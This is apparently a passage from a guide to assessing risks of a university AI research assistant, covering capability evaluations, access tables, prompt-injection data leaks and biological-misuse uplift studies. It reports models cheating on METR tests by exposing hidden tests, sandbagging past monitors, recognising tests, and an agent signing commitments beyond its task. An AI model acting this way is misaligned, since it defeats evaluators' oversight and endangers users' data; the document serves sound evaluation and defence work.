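In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, meaning the length of task it would complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes how METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, recorded how often it finished each, and calculated a time horizon from the results.

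GPT-5.6 Sol cheated repeatedly when METR tested it. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. On one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to judge its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same setup.

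| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, because benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both supported that conclusion.

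The university should choose a figure based on the harm it is assessing. If a researcher wants an honest analysis of her data, an attempt that cheats has failed, so 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three. That figure is a poor guide to misuse, because breaking out of a test's intended limits is a skill an intruder would find useful. The assessor should record the cheating as a separate hazard, with examples, and give the horizon as a range, stating how cheating attempts were scored at each end. METR also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can change how much a model cheats, so the assessor should record that wording too.

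Other tests leak in less dramatic ways. OpenAI is retiring a test that asks a model to predict which proteins will bind to a target, partly because some interim versions of its models could work out from a label in the test environment how many correct answers each problem had. Some leaks barely change the score. After finding three more unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Evaluators can tell how large a leak is only by reading the transcripts.

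### Tests at their ceiling and models that recognise a test

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so even a much better model could not score higher. OpenAI also suspects that two of its four tests of practical biology skills are at or near their ceiling, and it may retire both. Comparisons with humans have a similar limit. Once a model has beaten all 36 virologists on the VCT, comparing its successor with them can't show whether the successor is better.

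When the assistant scores near the maximum on a test, the assessor can still use the result as evidence that the capability is present, but needs a harder test to measure further improvement. Until one exists, the assessor should report the upper end of the capability range as "unknown".

A different problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) compared an early and a late version of a model from a single training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 2.0% of samples from the early version and 20.6% from the late one.

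A model's awareness that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Researchers altered how much o3 reasoned about being tested and found that such reasoning made it less likely to break rules covertly. Their safety training had cut covert actions by o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but they say that its recognition of the tests may explain part of that drop. Models' awareness of tests was still unreliable in 2025, and they often guessed wrong about what a test was for.

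A model's written reasoning may no longer be a good way to detect whether it knows it is being tested. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral tests.

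A model might deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research saw several models do this in situations designed to make underperformance useful to them. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. Neither result shows that a model has hidden a dangerous skill in an ordinary assessment, but assessors should be suspicious when a score falls for no clear reason. On the protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and the newer Astra scored 0.0%. Refusals are an unlikely explanation, because a variant trained to help with everything also scored zero. Nothing suggests sandbagging there either, but the score doesn't prove that Astra knows less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

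### Reading a low score and a high one

OpenAI treats all its capability scores as lower bounds, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability. A low score can still be evidence of inability. That evidence is strongest when the test is easier than the real task, the testers have removed the model's refusals and given it ample computing power, and the model repeatedly fails at the same step for a reason they understand. If an assistant tested this way cannot find a flaw in a simple practice system, it will probably not breach a hardened one soon.

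A low score from a few tries under default settings is weak evidence that the assistant can't do a task. If it fails all ten of ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

A high score establishes a hazard, but whether harm is feasible also depends on the resources of the person using the assistant. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the resources that help the actor get there, such as expertise, money, materials and access. AI can add some missing rungs but not others. For example, it can give excellent laboratory advice but not a virus or a laboratory, and it can write fluent propaganda but not provide an audience that trusts the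 author. In one laboratory trial that CSIS cites, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the work.

The same capability can therefore pose very different risks depending on whether a novice or a well-equipped group uses it. The gaps are smaller in cybersecurity, because the whole operation takes place on computers and the model can carry out many of the steps itself.

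Two developers have given seemingly opposite ratings to models with similar VCT scores. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, based on what the model could help a novice do. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as Limited, based on what the release adds to the open-weight models people can already download, some of which score higher than Beam. Both ratings are defensible, though Reflection AI's has a weakness because its baseline moves with each release.

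The university's assistant can name between 18% and 42% of the invented volunteers. The number of real volunteers this puts in danger depends on which drafts the assistant can open, who asks it for names and what they do with those names. The assessor enters the range in the risk register as a hazard and leaves the likelihood column blank for now.

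## Listing what the assistant can reach and change

The university's assistant can endanger a real volunteer only if it can open a draft that describes one. The assessor builds an access table to find out which drafts the assistant can open and where it could send their contents. The table has a row for each tool, data store, account and network the assistant can use, and columns for what it can read, write, send and spend there, whether the effects are reversible, whose authority it uses, and whether a person must confirm the action.

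### Filling in a row

For the university's email connection, the assessor writes "the researcher's whole mailbox, including attachments" under "read", because "yes" would be accurate but not much help. The mailbox holds years of drafts from co-authors and papers that journals have sent for review, whereas the university had assumed that the assistant would see only the manuscripts researchers upload.

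The sensitivity of the data a tool handles matters as much as the action it performs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) classifies tools by type of action, sensitivity of the data, and whether the effects reach beyond the user's own environment. For example, reading a bank record changes nothing, but the record is still sensitive.

The assessor enters drafts, folders and deletions under "write", and messages to anyone under "send". The "spend" column should include commitments as well as payments, because an email that accepts a supplier's quotation may bind the university even though the assistant has no bank card. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that handles invoices and tries to renew a lapsing subscription so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's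 limits, but signing contracts is not part of the job it was given.

A deleted message may be recoverable for a month, but a sent message can't be taken back. OpenAI suggests identifying the most serious effect an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. If the assistant can send email without confirmation, it could send out every manuscript in the mailbox. If the researcher has to confirm each email, the most serious effect is sending one message that she has approved, possibly without reading it.

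The authority column records whose permissions the assistant uses. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company agent that serves all staff through one powerful account. An employee who lacks permission to open a file can ask the agent for its contents. An assistant that acts with each user's own permissions avoids this problem, but it can do whatever that user can do, in her name.

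### Listing actions or products

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, from the Singapore government's technology agency GovTech, can help the assessor notice missing entries. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists 13 capabilities in three groups. It defines a capability as an action that a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has, so the term covers permission as well as skill.

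| ARC group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and managing goals; delegating to other agents; choosing tools |
| Interaction | Conversing in ordinary language; handling images, audio and video; official communication; business transactions; internet and search access; operating a computer by mouse and keyboard; using other software interfaces |
| Operational | Running code; managing files and data; managing systems |

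Khoo and colleagues argue for listing actions instead of products. Many search services do the same job, while a single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, allows several different actions. Rules for every product would be too detailed and soon out of date. Listing actions also lets an organisation give riskier systems more scrutiny. For example, their imaginary research agent has three of the listed capabilities and their imaginary coding agent has seven. People without technical training can also follow a discussion of actions more easily.

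The argument works well for a first pass, but the capability list doesn't fully cover the university's email. ARC's "official communication" covers messages that formally represent an organisation, which excludes an informal note to a friend at another university, even though that note can leak a manuscript just as well. An assessor who uses only the capability list will also miss memory, which the framework treats as a component of the agent, and access controls, which it puts under system design.

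The particular product also matters when two tools perform the same action in different ways. One of the framework's safeguards against malicious websites is to use a structured search service instead of copying whole web pages, though both count as internet access. Running code is much less hazardous without a network connection. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it restricted the terminal's network requests to downloading images, certain datasets and related information.

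A badly built tool may fail to check who is asking before it performs a privileged action, and only testing that tool will reveal the fault. Tools also change, and OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector.

Tool descriptions are an imperfect guide to what tools do. Yan had a language model label 100 unfamiliar tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. The model matched the human reviewers' full set of action labels for 69% of the tools. The sample deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the model might do better on ordinary ones. But the reviewers also relied only on the descriptions and did not run the tools, so even perfect agreement would not have shown what the tools do.

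The access table uses both approaches. Each row names a product and its version, and the columns list actions.

### The shift towards tools that act

Agents increasingly use tools that change things. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied public tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. Developers publish these tools in small programs called MCP servers. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of such servers, and found 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates, entries that no GitHub user had starred, and anything that was not a working server with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

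An AI model then sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. They make up only 36% of published tools, while perception tools make up 51%, so developers download action tools disproportionately often. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are hard to list in an access table because an agent with a browser can read, write, send messages and spend money on almost any website.

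These figures are a rough guide to how often the tools are used. Download counts existed for only 3,854 of the servers, and Stein had to treat each download as one use of every tool on the server, though a developer may download a tool and never run it. The collection also omits companies' private tools and many of the connectors built into chatbots. Software and IT tools make up 67% of the collection and scientific research tools only 5%, so the study cannot show how often research assistants act. It does give an operator reason to check whether an assistant it approved for reading has since acquired tools for writing.

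### Memory, other agents and laboratory equipment

Some assistants keep notes from one session to the next. In the access table, this memory counts as a data store that the assistant can both read and write. A manuscript it reads on Monday may still be in its notes on Tuesday, when it is browsing the web for a different task. A false or malicious note can also affect work long after the researcher has forgotten where it came from. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off to keep attackers from extracting data from it. But without memory, researchers have to explain their projects again each session.

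If an assistant can delegate work to other agents, its row has to include everything those agents can reach. Goel gives the example of a coding agent in a restricted environment that can start automated jobs with wider network access and more powerful credentials than its own. A table that listed only the agent's own access would make it look well contained. The assessor should also record who can stop delegated work because, as OpenAI notes, ending a task might not cancel credentials it has already passed to another service.

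With laboratory equipment, "write" means a physical change. If the chemistry department connects a robot that dispenses liquids, starting a run will use up chemicals and machine time, and no backup can restore a ruined sample. The person who confirms a run should be in the room and able to see what is loaded. Reading the robot's results and starting a run should have separate rows, because the department may get most of the benefit from reading the results alone.

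### Permissions in combination

A permission that is tolerable alone can be dangerous when combined with others. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. With all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to make the assistant collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this theft, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to give the instruction, or no way to receive the data.

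The ways an assistant can send information out are easy to overlook. Willison notes that loading an image from a website can pass data to the site's owner, and so can a link if the user clicks it. A single product may also combine exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to send information out. The GitHub connection he describes could read public messages that anyone could post, open private code, and publish changes.

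Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule, crediting Willison and a similar policy from Chromium, the open-source browser project. Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete files or move money.

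Meta's example of a web research assistant has no access to private data. It runs its browser in a closed environment and does not log in to anything. The university cannot copy this design, because its researchers want help with unpublished manuscripts. But Meta also allows an agent's capabilities to change partway through a session. The assistant could search the web first, then permanently lose its means of communication before it opens the manuscript.

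The rule has limits, some of which Meta acknowledges. It does not cover an agent's own mistakes, such as attaching the wrong manuscript to an email. It also does not stop a malicious web page from putting a false claim into a report. Meta counts that as a less serious outcome, but false findings are on the university's list of harms. Memory can get around the limit on each session by carrying private text from a session without web access into one with it. And it isn't always clear what counts as trustworthy, since a message from a colleague's account may come from someone who has stolen it.

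Checking every combination of tools separately soon becomes impractical. Four tools make 11 combinations of two or more, and ten tools make 1,013. It is quicker to label each row with whichever of the three properties it has, then look for groups of rows that together have all three. This will catch leaks of the kind Willison describes but not every harmful sequence of actions. Khoo and colleagues count interactions between capabilities among the risks that commonly remain after an organisation adds safeguards.

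### Least privilege and what it costs

*Least privilege* is the principle that a system should have only the access its task requires, because it can't misuse a command line or a password that it doesn't have. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 five tools, including a command line. In four of ten runs, the agent used the command line for a job that needed only file reading and writing. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. In another scenario, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs when secrets were available in its environment.

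Tight permissions make an assistant less useful and take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating a coding agent as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If the university's assistant could open only one folder, researchers would have to move files into it, and some tasks would stop halfway because a file was missing.

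OpenAI warns that people may turn to less governed tools when controls make legitimate work difficult. At the university, those tools are personal chatbots, which already leak manuscripts at five times the rate the university would accept from the assistant. If tight permissions drove researchers back to the chatbots, leaks could increase. The university can make the permissions less inconvenient by granting temporary access. For example, a researcher could open her mailbox to the assistant for one task, and the permission would expire when the task ends.

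### Whether people read what they confirm

Requiring a person's approval may make a risky permission safer without making the assistant much less useful, but only if the assistant asks and the person reads the request. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked before 91% of the actions that required confirmation, and before at least 99.9% of critical ones, such as sending high-stakes messages. The tests did not measure whether users read the requests.

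The evidence suggests that users often don't read permission requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

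Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. They might have been more careful with their own files, though probably not careful enough to close a gap that large.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people checked the agent's work varied with their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They also cite an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between what reviewers said they intended to do and what they did.

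Setting rules in advance does not necessarily help. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group's rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually. It had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

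The wording of an approval request may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. By contrast, Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes. That may be because people read plans more carefully, or because a plan contains more to disagree with.

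In the access table's confirmation column, the assessor should therefore write more than "yes" and note what the person will see and how often. A request to send an email should show the recipient, the attachments and the full text. The average researcher gives the assistant 20 tasks a year. Even if every task ended in an email, she would see far fewer requests in a year than some programmers see in a day, so fatigue should be less of a problem. But even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so the university should not count on confirmation to stop most bad emails.

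### The university's access table

The university fills in the table for the configuration it is considering. The last column shows which parts of Willison's combination each row supplies.

| Item | Read | Write | Send | Spend | Reversible? | Whose authority | Must a person confirm? | Part in a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Public pages | Nothing | Search terms, page addresses | Nothing | No | University service account | No | Untrusted content; way out |
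| Uploaded files | Files attached to the task | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No changes to reverse | The researcher | No | Private data; sometimes untrusted content |
| Python | Files attached to the task | Temporary files | Nothing | Computing time | Yes, apart from time used | Restricted system account | No | None by itself |
| Email account | Whole mailbox and attachments | Drafts, folders, deletions | Messages to anyone | Commitments made by email | Sent messages no; deletions for 30 days | The researcher | Before sending only | **All three** |

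The full table has four more rows, for memory, other agents, laboratory equipment and the campus network. Each is marked "none", so that anyone who later connects one has to change the table.

The email account alone is enough to create the dangerous combination, because anyone can email a researcher, her mailbox contains manuscripts, and the assistant can send messages. Withdrawing web search would not remove this risk.

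Web search and uploaded files together also complete the combination, though by a more limited route. The assistant could put a sentence from a manuscript into the address of a web page it requests, and the page's owner could then read it in the server's records. The university can mostly prevent this by letting the assistant visit only addresses that the search service returns, though the assistant would then be unable to open some useful links. The search company would still see the search terms.

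The question in the scope was which tool to withdraw first, but the table suggests that the university could withdraw only some email permissions. If the assistant could write drafts but not send them, researchers would send the messages themselves and still save most of the time the assistant saves them now. The university would also have to withdraw permission to delete, or a stranger could email the assistant instructions to empty the mailbox. Finally, it could let the assistant read only the messages a researcher selects, so that the assistant could identify volunteers only from drafts a researcher had chosen to give it.

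## Paths on which a user misuses the assistant

The access table shows what the assistant can open and change, but a permission leads to misuse only if somebody wants to use it for harm. To identify possible misuse, an assessor can list types of user and types of aim, combine every user with every aim, and divide each combination into stages. This is more reliable than imagining harmful users one at a time, because an assessor who does that will probably think of people who were recently in the news.

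### Users, aims and stages

| Type of user | What they usually have | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Time, and in rare cases a motive | Knowledge of the field |
| Trained expert | Knowledge, practice, equipment | Knowledge of neighbouring fields; spare hours |
| Organised group | Money and several pairs of hands | A way into the university |
| Insider | Legitimate access to the thing they would harm | Often some technical skill |

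People are novices only in relation to a field, so a distinguished historian counts as a novice in virology. The university does not open its assistant to the public, so an organised group would have to steal an account or recruit a member of staff. When a person fits two types, the assessor uses the type that assumes the person has more to start with.

The university considers four aims: publishing a fabricated study, naming an anonymous volunteer, forwarding someone else's manuscript, and attacking people or computer systems elsewhere. Four users and four aims make 16 combinations. Forwarding a manuscript takes no expertise, so the assessor merges the novice and the expert for that aim, which leaves 15.

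For each combination of user and harm, the assessor asks what the user still lacks at each stage and whether the assistant supplies it. To name a volunteer in a drug trial, a user must get the draft, pick out the identifying details, match them to public records and confirm the match. The trial's data manager already knows the names, so the assistant adds nothing and the assessor does not record a path. A researcher in another department, who received the draft for comment, has the details but lacks the patience to match them. In the tests, the assistant named between 18% and 42% of the invented volunteers, so the assessor lists this path and marks the matching as the assistant's contribution.

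An assistant can increase the risk of misuse even when the user already has everything needed to cause harm. CSIS recommends recording changes in speed, scale, reliability and concealment, as well as in the expertise required. For example, a skilled researcher could identify one trial volunteer by hand in an afternoon, but might not bother to identify all 300 unless software did the work.

### An attack tree for a fraudulent paper

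An *attack tree* is a diagram of the ways to reach a harmful goal. The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the method in the late 1990s. The goal is at the top, and each branch below it is something the attacker needs. An AND branch requires everything beneath it, while an OR branch requires only one of the things beneath it.

Take a researcher who needs one more publication before his contract ends and decides to invent a study.

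- **Goal: a journal publishes a study that never took place (AND)**
  - Data that look real (OR)
    - He invents the figures by hand
    - He alters the figures from a real study
    - The assistant generates them
  - A convincing manuscript (OR)
    - He writes it
    - The assistant writes it
  - An answer to questions about ethical approval (OR)
    - He cites the approval of an older study
    - He describes a type of study that needs none
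  - Acceptance (OR)
    - The reviewers do not ask for the original records
    - The journal barely reviews its papers

He needs one item from each of the four groups, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 routes. Removing the two items that use the assistant leaves 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes. These eight are the baseline, and he could still take them if the assistant refused both requests every time.

The tree is most useful for comparing safeguards. Blocking one item in an OR group pushes the researcher towards the others, so if the assistant refuses to generate data, he may just go back to inventing it by hand. Adding a requirement under an AND branch makes all 24 routes harder. If the university required researchers to deposit signed consent forms and instrument files before submitting a paper, he would have to forge those too.

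The number of routes does not show how likely fraud is. To estimate that, the assessor will need to assign probabilities to the stages. The tree also leaves out volume, so it would look the same for a desperate researcher who wants one paper and a group that wants hundreds of fabricated papers to sell, although the assistant's ability to write quickly is worth far more to the group.

### Two other ways to describe a path

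Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses *E-T-C analysis*, which describes a threat by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. In the fraud case, the environment is an assistant with web search and Python at a university that does not check original records. The threat source is the researcher with the expiring contract, and the enabling capability is the assistant's ability to produce plausible data and prose.

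The assessor can then change one element and keep the other two. If the environment also includes email, the same man could have the assistant answer the journal's questions under the names of invented co-authors. If the threat source is instead a student who has never seen a real data set, the capability matters more, because the student could not invent convincing figures by hand.

Shanghai AI Lab uses the analysis to set red lines, which are outcomes it considers intolerable, and yellow lines, which are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. It tested 18 models available by July 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks either, but that result is out of date because GPT-6 Astra has since been rated Critical. In biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow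 line, and it said that firmer claims would need more detailed threat modelling.

*Pathway modelling* follows events forward in time. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) traces a hazard to an event and then to a consequence. The cyber example runs from a model with offensive skills, through an attack, to consequences such as damaged infrastructure or a disrupted supply chain. Chin then looks for places to intervene, either at the model or at the target's defences.

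In the fraud case, the attack tree ends when the journal publishes the study, because the researcher has what he wanted. The pathway continues as other scientists cite the study, a guideline panel includes it, and patients receive a treatment that does not work. The assessor can therefore see that retracting the paper before the panel meets could still prevent the harm.

| Method | What it finds in the fraud case | What it tends to miss |
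|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | Two other ways to get data if the assistant refuses | Volume, timing, and harm after the goal |
| E-T-C analysis | The same researcher is more dangerous with email | The steps in between |
| Pathway modelling | Patients harmed after publication, and a chance to retract | Alternative routes to the same event |

E-T-C analysis takes the least work of these methods. Each combination needs only a few lines, so a small team can analyze all 15. The team can then draw attack trees for the few that look worst and extend those trees to show who would be hurt.

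### Biological misuse by stage

To check whether its own tools and users change the developer's results for severe biological harm, the university needs a description of the stages but no technical detail about them.

Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long pathway. A person would then still have to obtain materials, make and test something that works, and release it.

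| Stage | What a novice lacks | What an assistant might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The ability to find and understand scattered sources | A great deal |
| Materials | Money, equipment, a credible reason to buy | Nothing physical; possibly help in evading suppliers' checks |
| Practical skill | Practice, and the judgement to see what went wrong | Some help, in an amount that researchers dispute |
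| Release | Planning and organisation | Largely untested |

The American non-profit MITRE (2024), which advises the government, judged that a lack of equipment, materials and *tacit knowledge* would hold back most people who tried to use AI in biotechnology. Tacit knowledge is know-how gained by practice and hard to write down. Two years later, *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, quoted experts who still put the cost of equipment and materials in the tens of thousands of dollars.

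Before any of these stages, a user must have a motive to cause harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. People with the skill to carry out such an attack very rarely want to. The worry is that AI could give some of that skill to the few people who do.

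Release has received the least testing. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent. The cult had made the chemical but had not worked out how to release it effectively, and many more people could have died if it had. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that this operational side is less well understood than the laboratory side, which is where most evaluations stop. An assessor should write "not tested" in the row for release, because nobody knows enough to rate the risk "low".

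For a university, the table looks quite different for an insider than for a novice. A trained biologist already has a laboratory, an account with suppliers and years of practice. The assistant's email access adds little, because she could place the same order herself. But she may lack knowledge from a neighbouring field, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts may use AI to fill that kind of gap.

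### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested the practical-skill stage. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model the laboratory work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

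The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received only safety training and some general advice on using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One of the trial's researchers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised many experts.

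The AI group did better on smaller measures. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest case was growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

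The main result is weak evidence of no effect because there were so few successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also began partway along the path, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

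### The computer-based study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested the information stage in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their 57 novices answered hard biology questions or wrote code for biological problems, sometimes for up to 13 hours. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering, and each usually did one long task, either with AI or without it.

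People with AI did better than people with only the internet on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, those with AI scored 27.7% and those with only the internet scored 5.1%.

The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, although the abstract describes it as "4.16× more accurate". Overall accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The distinction matters because an assessor who multiplied a 30% success rate by 4.16 would get 125%, which is impossible.

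The exception among the eight was a long virology task, on which the two groups scored about the same (53.4% with AI, 58.2% without). Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for this task, and they think this removed the need to search for it. If so, much of the help on other tasks may have come from finding the right source, which is what a research assistant is for. This explanation is tentative because they also left out part of the task's instructions by mistake.

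On many tasks, the models working alone scored higher than the novices using them. The novices did not always know which answer to trust, and they would often have scored higher by copying the best model's answer.

### Why the results can both be right

If AI had raised the odds of success in the laboratory as much as it did at the computer, about 17 of the 77 people with AI would have completed the core tasks, but only four did. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so AI probably helped less in the laboratory, at least for these people and these models.

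The studies measured different stages. A computer task ends once the person has the correct answer, but in the laboratory the person must then carry out the work, and the main measure required the same person to complete three difficult tasks. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hand movements are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

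Poor advice was also part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right components from a list before starting any lab work. The original records showed that 56 people had requested the correct components and only 12 had completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong components and then used them. Only 29 people started the lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, so poor manual skill explains fewer of the failures than the original records suggested.

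We cannot know how the others would have done with a good plan. Still, the models had often given wrong advice on a purely computational choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The researchers expect a new trial could find more uplift.

Neither study provides direct evidence about experts. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested biology experts as well as students and found at most a mild and inconclusive benefit, but the model it used, GPT-4, is now several generations old. The uses that companies have caught suggest that trained people do pose a risk. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, relaying a report in The Guardian, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which researchers tried to use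 its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some of them got round the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests. Legitimate laboratories also run similar experiments, so the cases do not prove that anyone meant harm. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian that AI used by such people amplifies the expertise they already have.

The 5.2% and 6.6% figures come from beginners using models from mid-2025, so the university's assessor should not enter them in the register as evidence about its biologists. The entry for experts using current models should be "unknown".

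### Requests that are harmless one at a time

The researcher with the expiring contract would probably build a fraudulent paper through separate requests, each with an innocent use, rather than ask for a fake study. He might first ask for simulated patient data to test a statistics program, which is an ordinary and often sensible request. The next day he might ask for help describing how a trial recruited its patients, and a week later for a polite reply to a reviewer.

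The assessor can test for this path by asking a colleague to split the whole fabricated study into a dozen innocent-looking requests, then counting how many of the pieces the assistant delivers. It will probably deliver most of them. A test that sends one harmful request at a time will miss this path. The count is also more useful for the register than the refusal rate for blunt requests, because a patient user will avoid making those.

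The university could also search all of a researcher's tasks for combinations, but researchers would have good reason to object to somebody reading months of their unfinished work, and false alarms would be common. David Kainer, a computational biologist quoted by Lianhe Zaobao, warns that malicious and normal research often use very similar methods of analysis. The record may also be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues note that an adversary can spread the work over several models to evade the safeguards of each, and the university would see only the part that went through its own assistant.

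A practical rule is to assume that a determined user can get the assistant's help with any step that has an innocent version, and then to look for the step that has none. In the fraud case, that step is submitting invented results as real. The researcher does this at the journal, outside the assistant, so the journal is a better place for a check than the wording of his requests.

### Models that anyone can download

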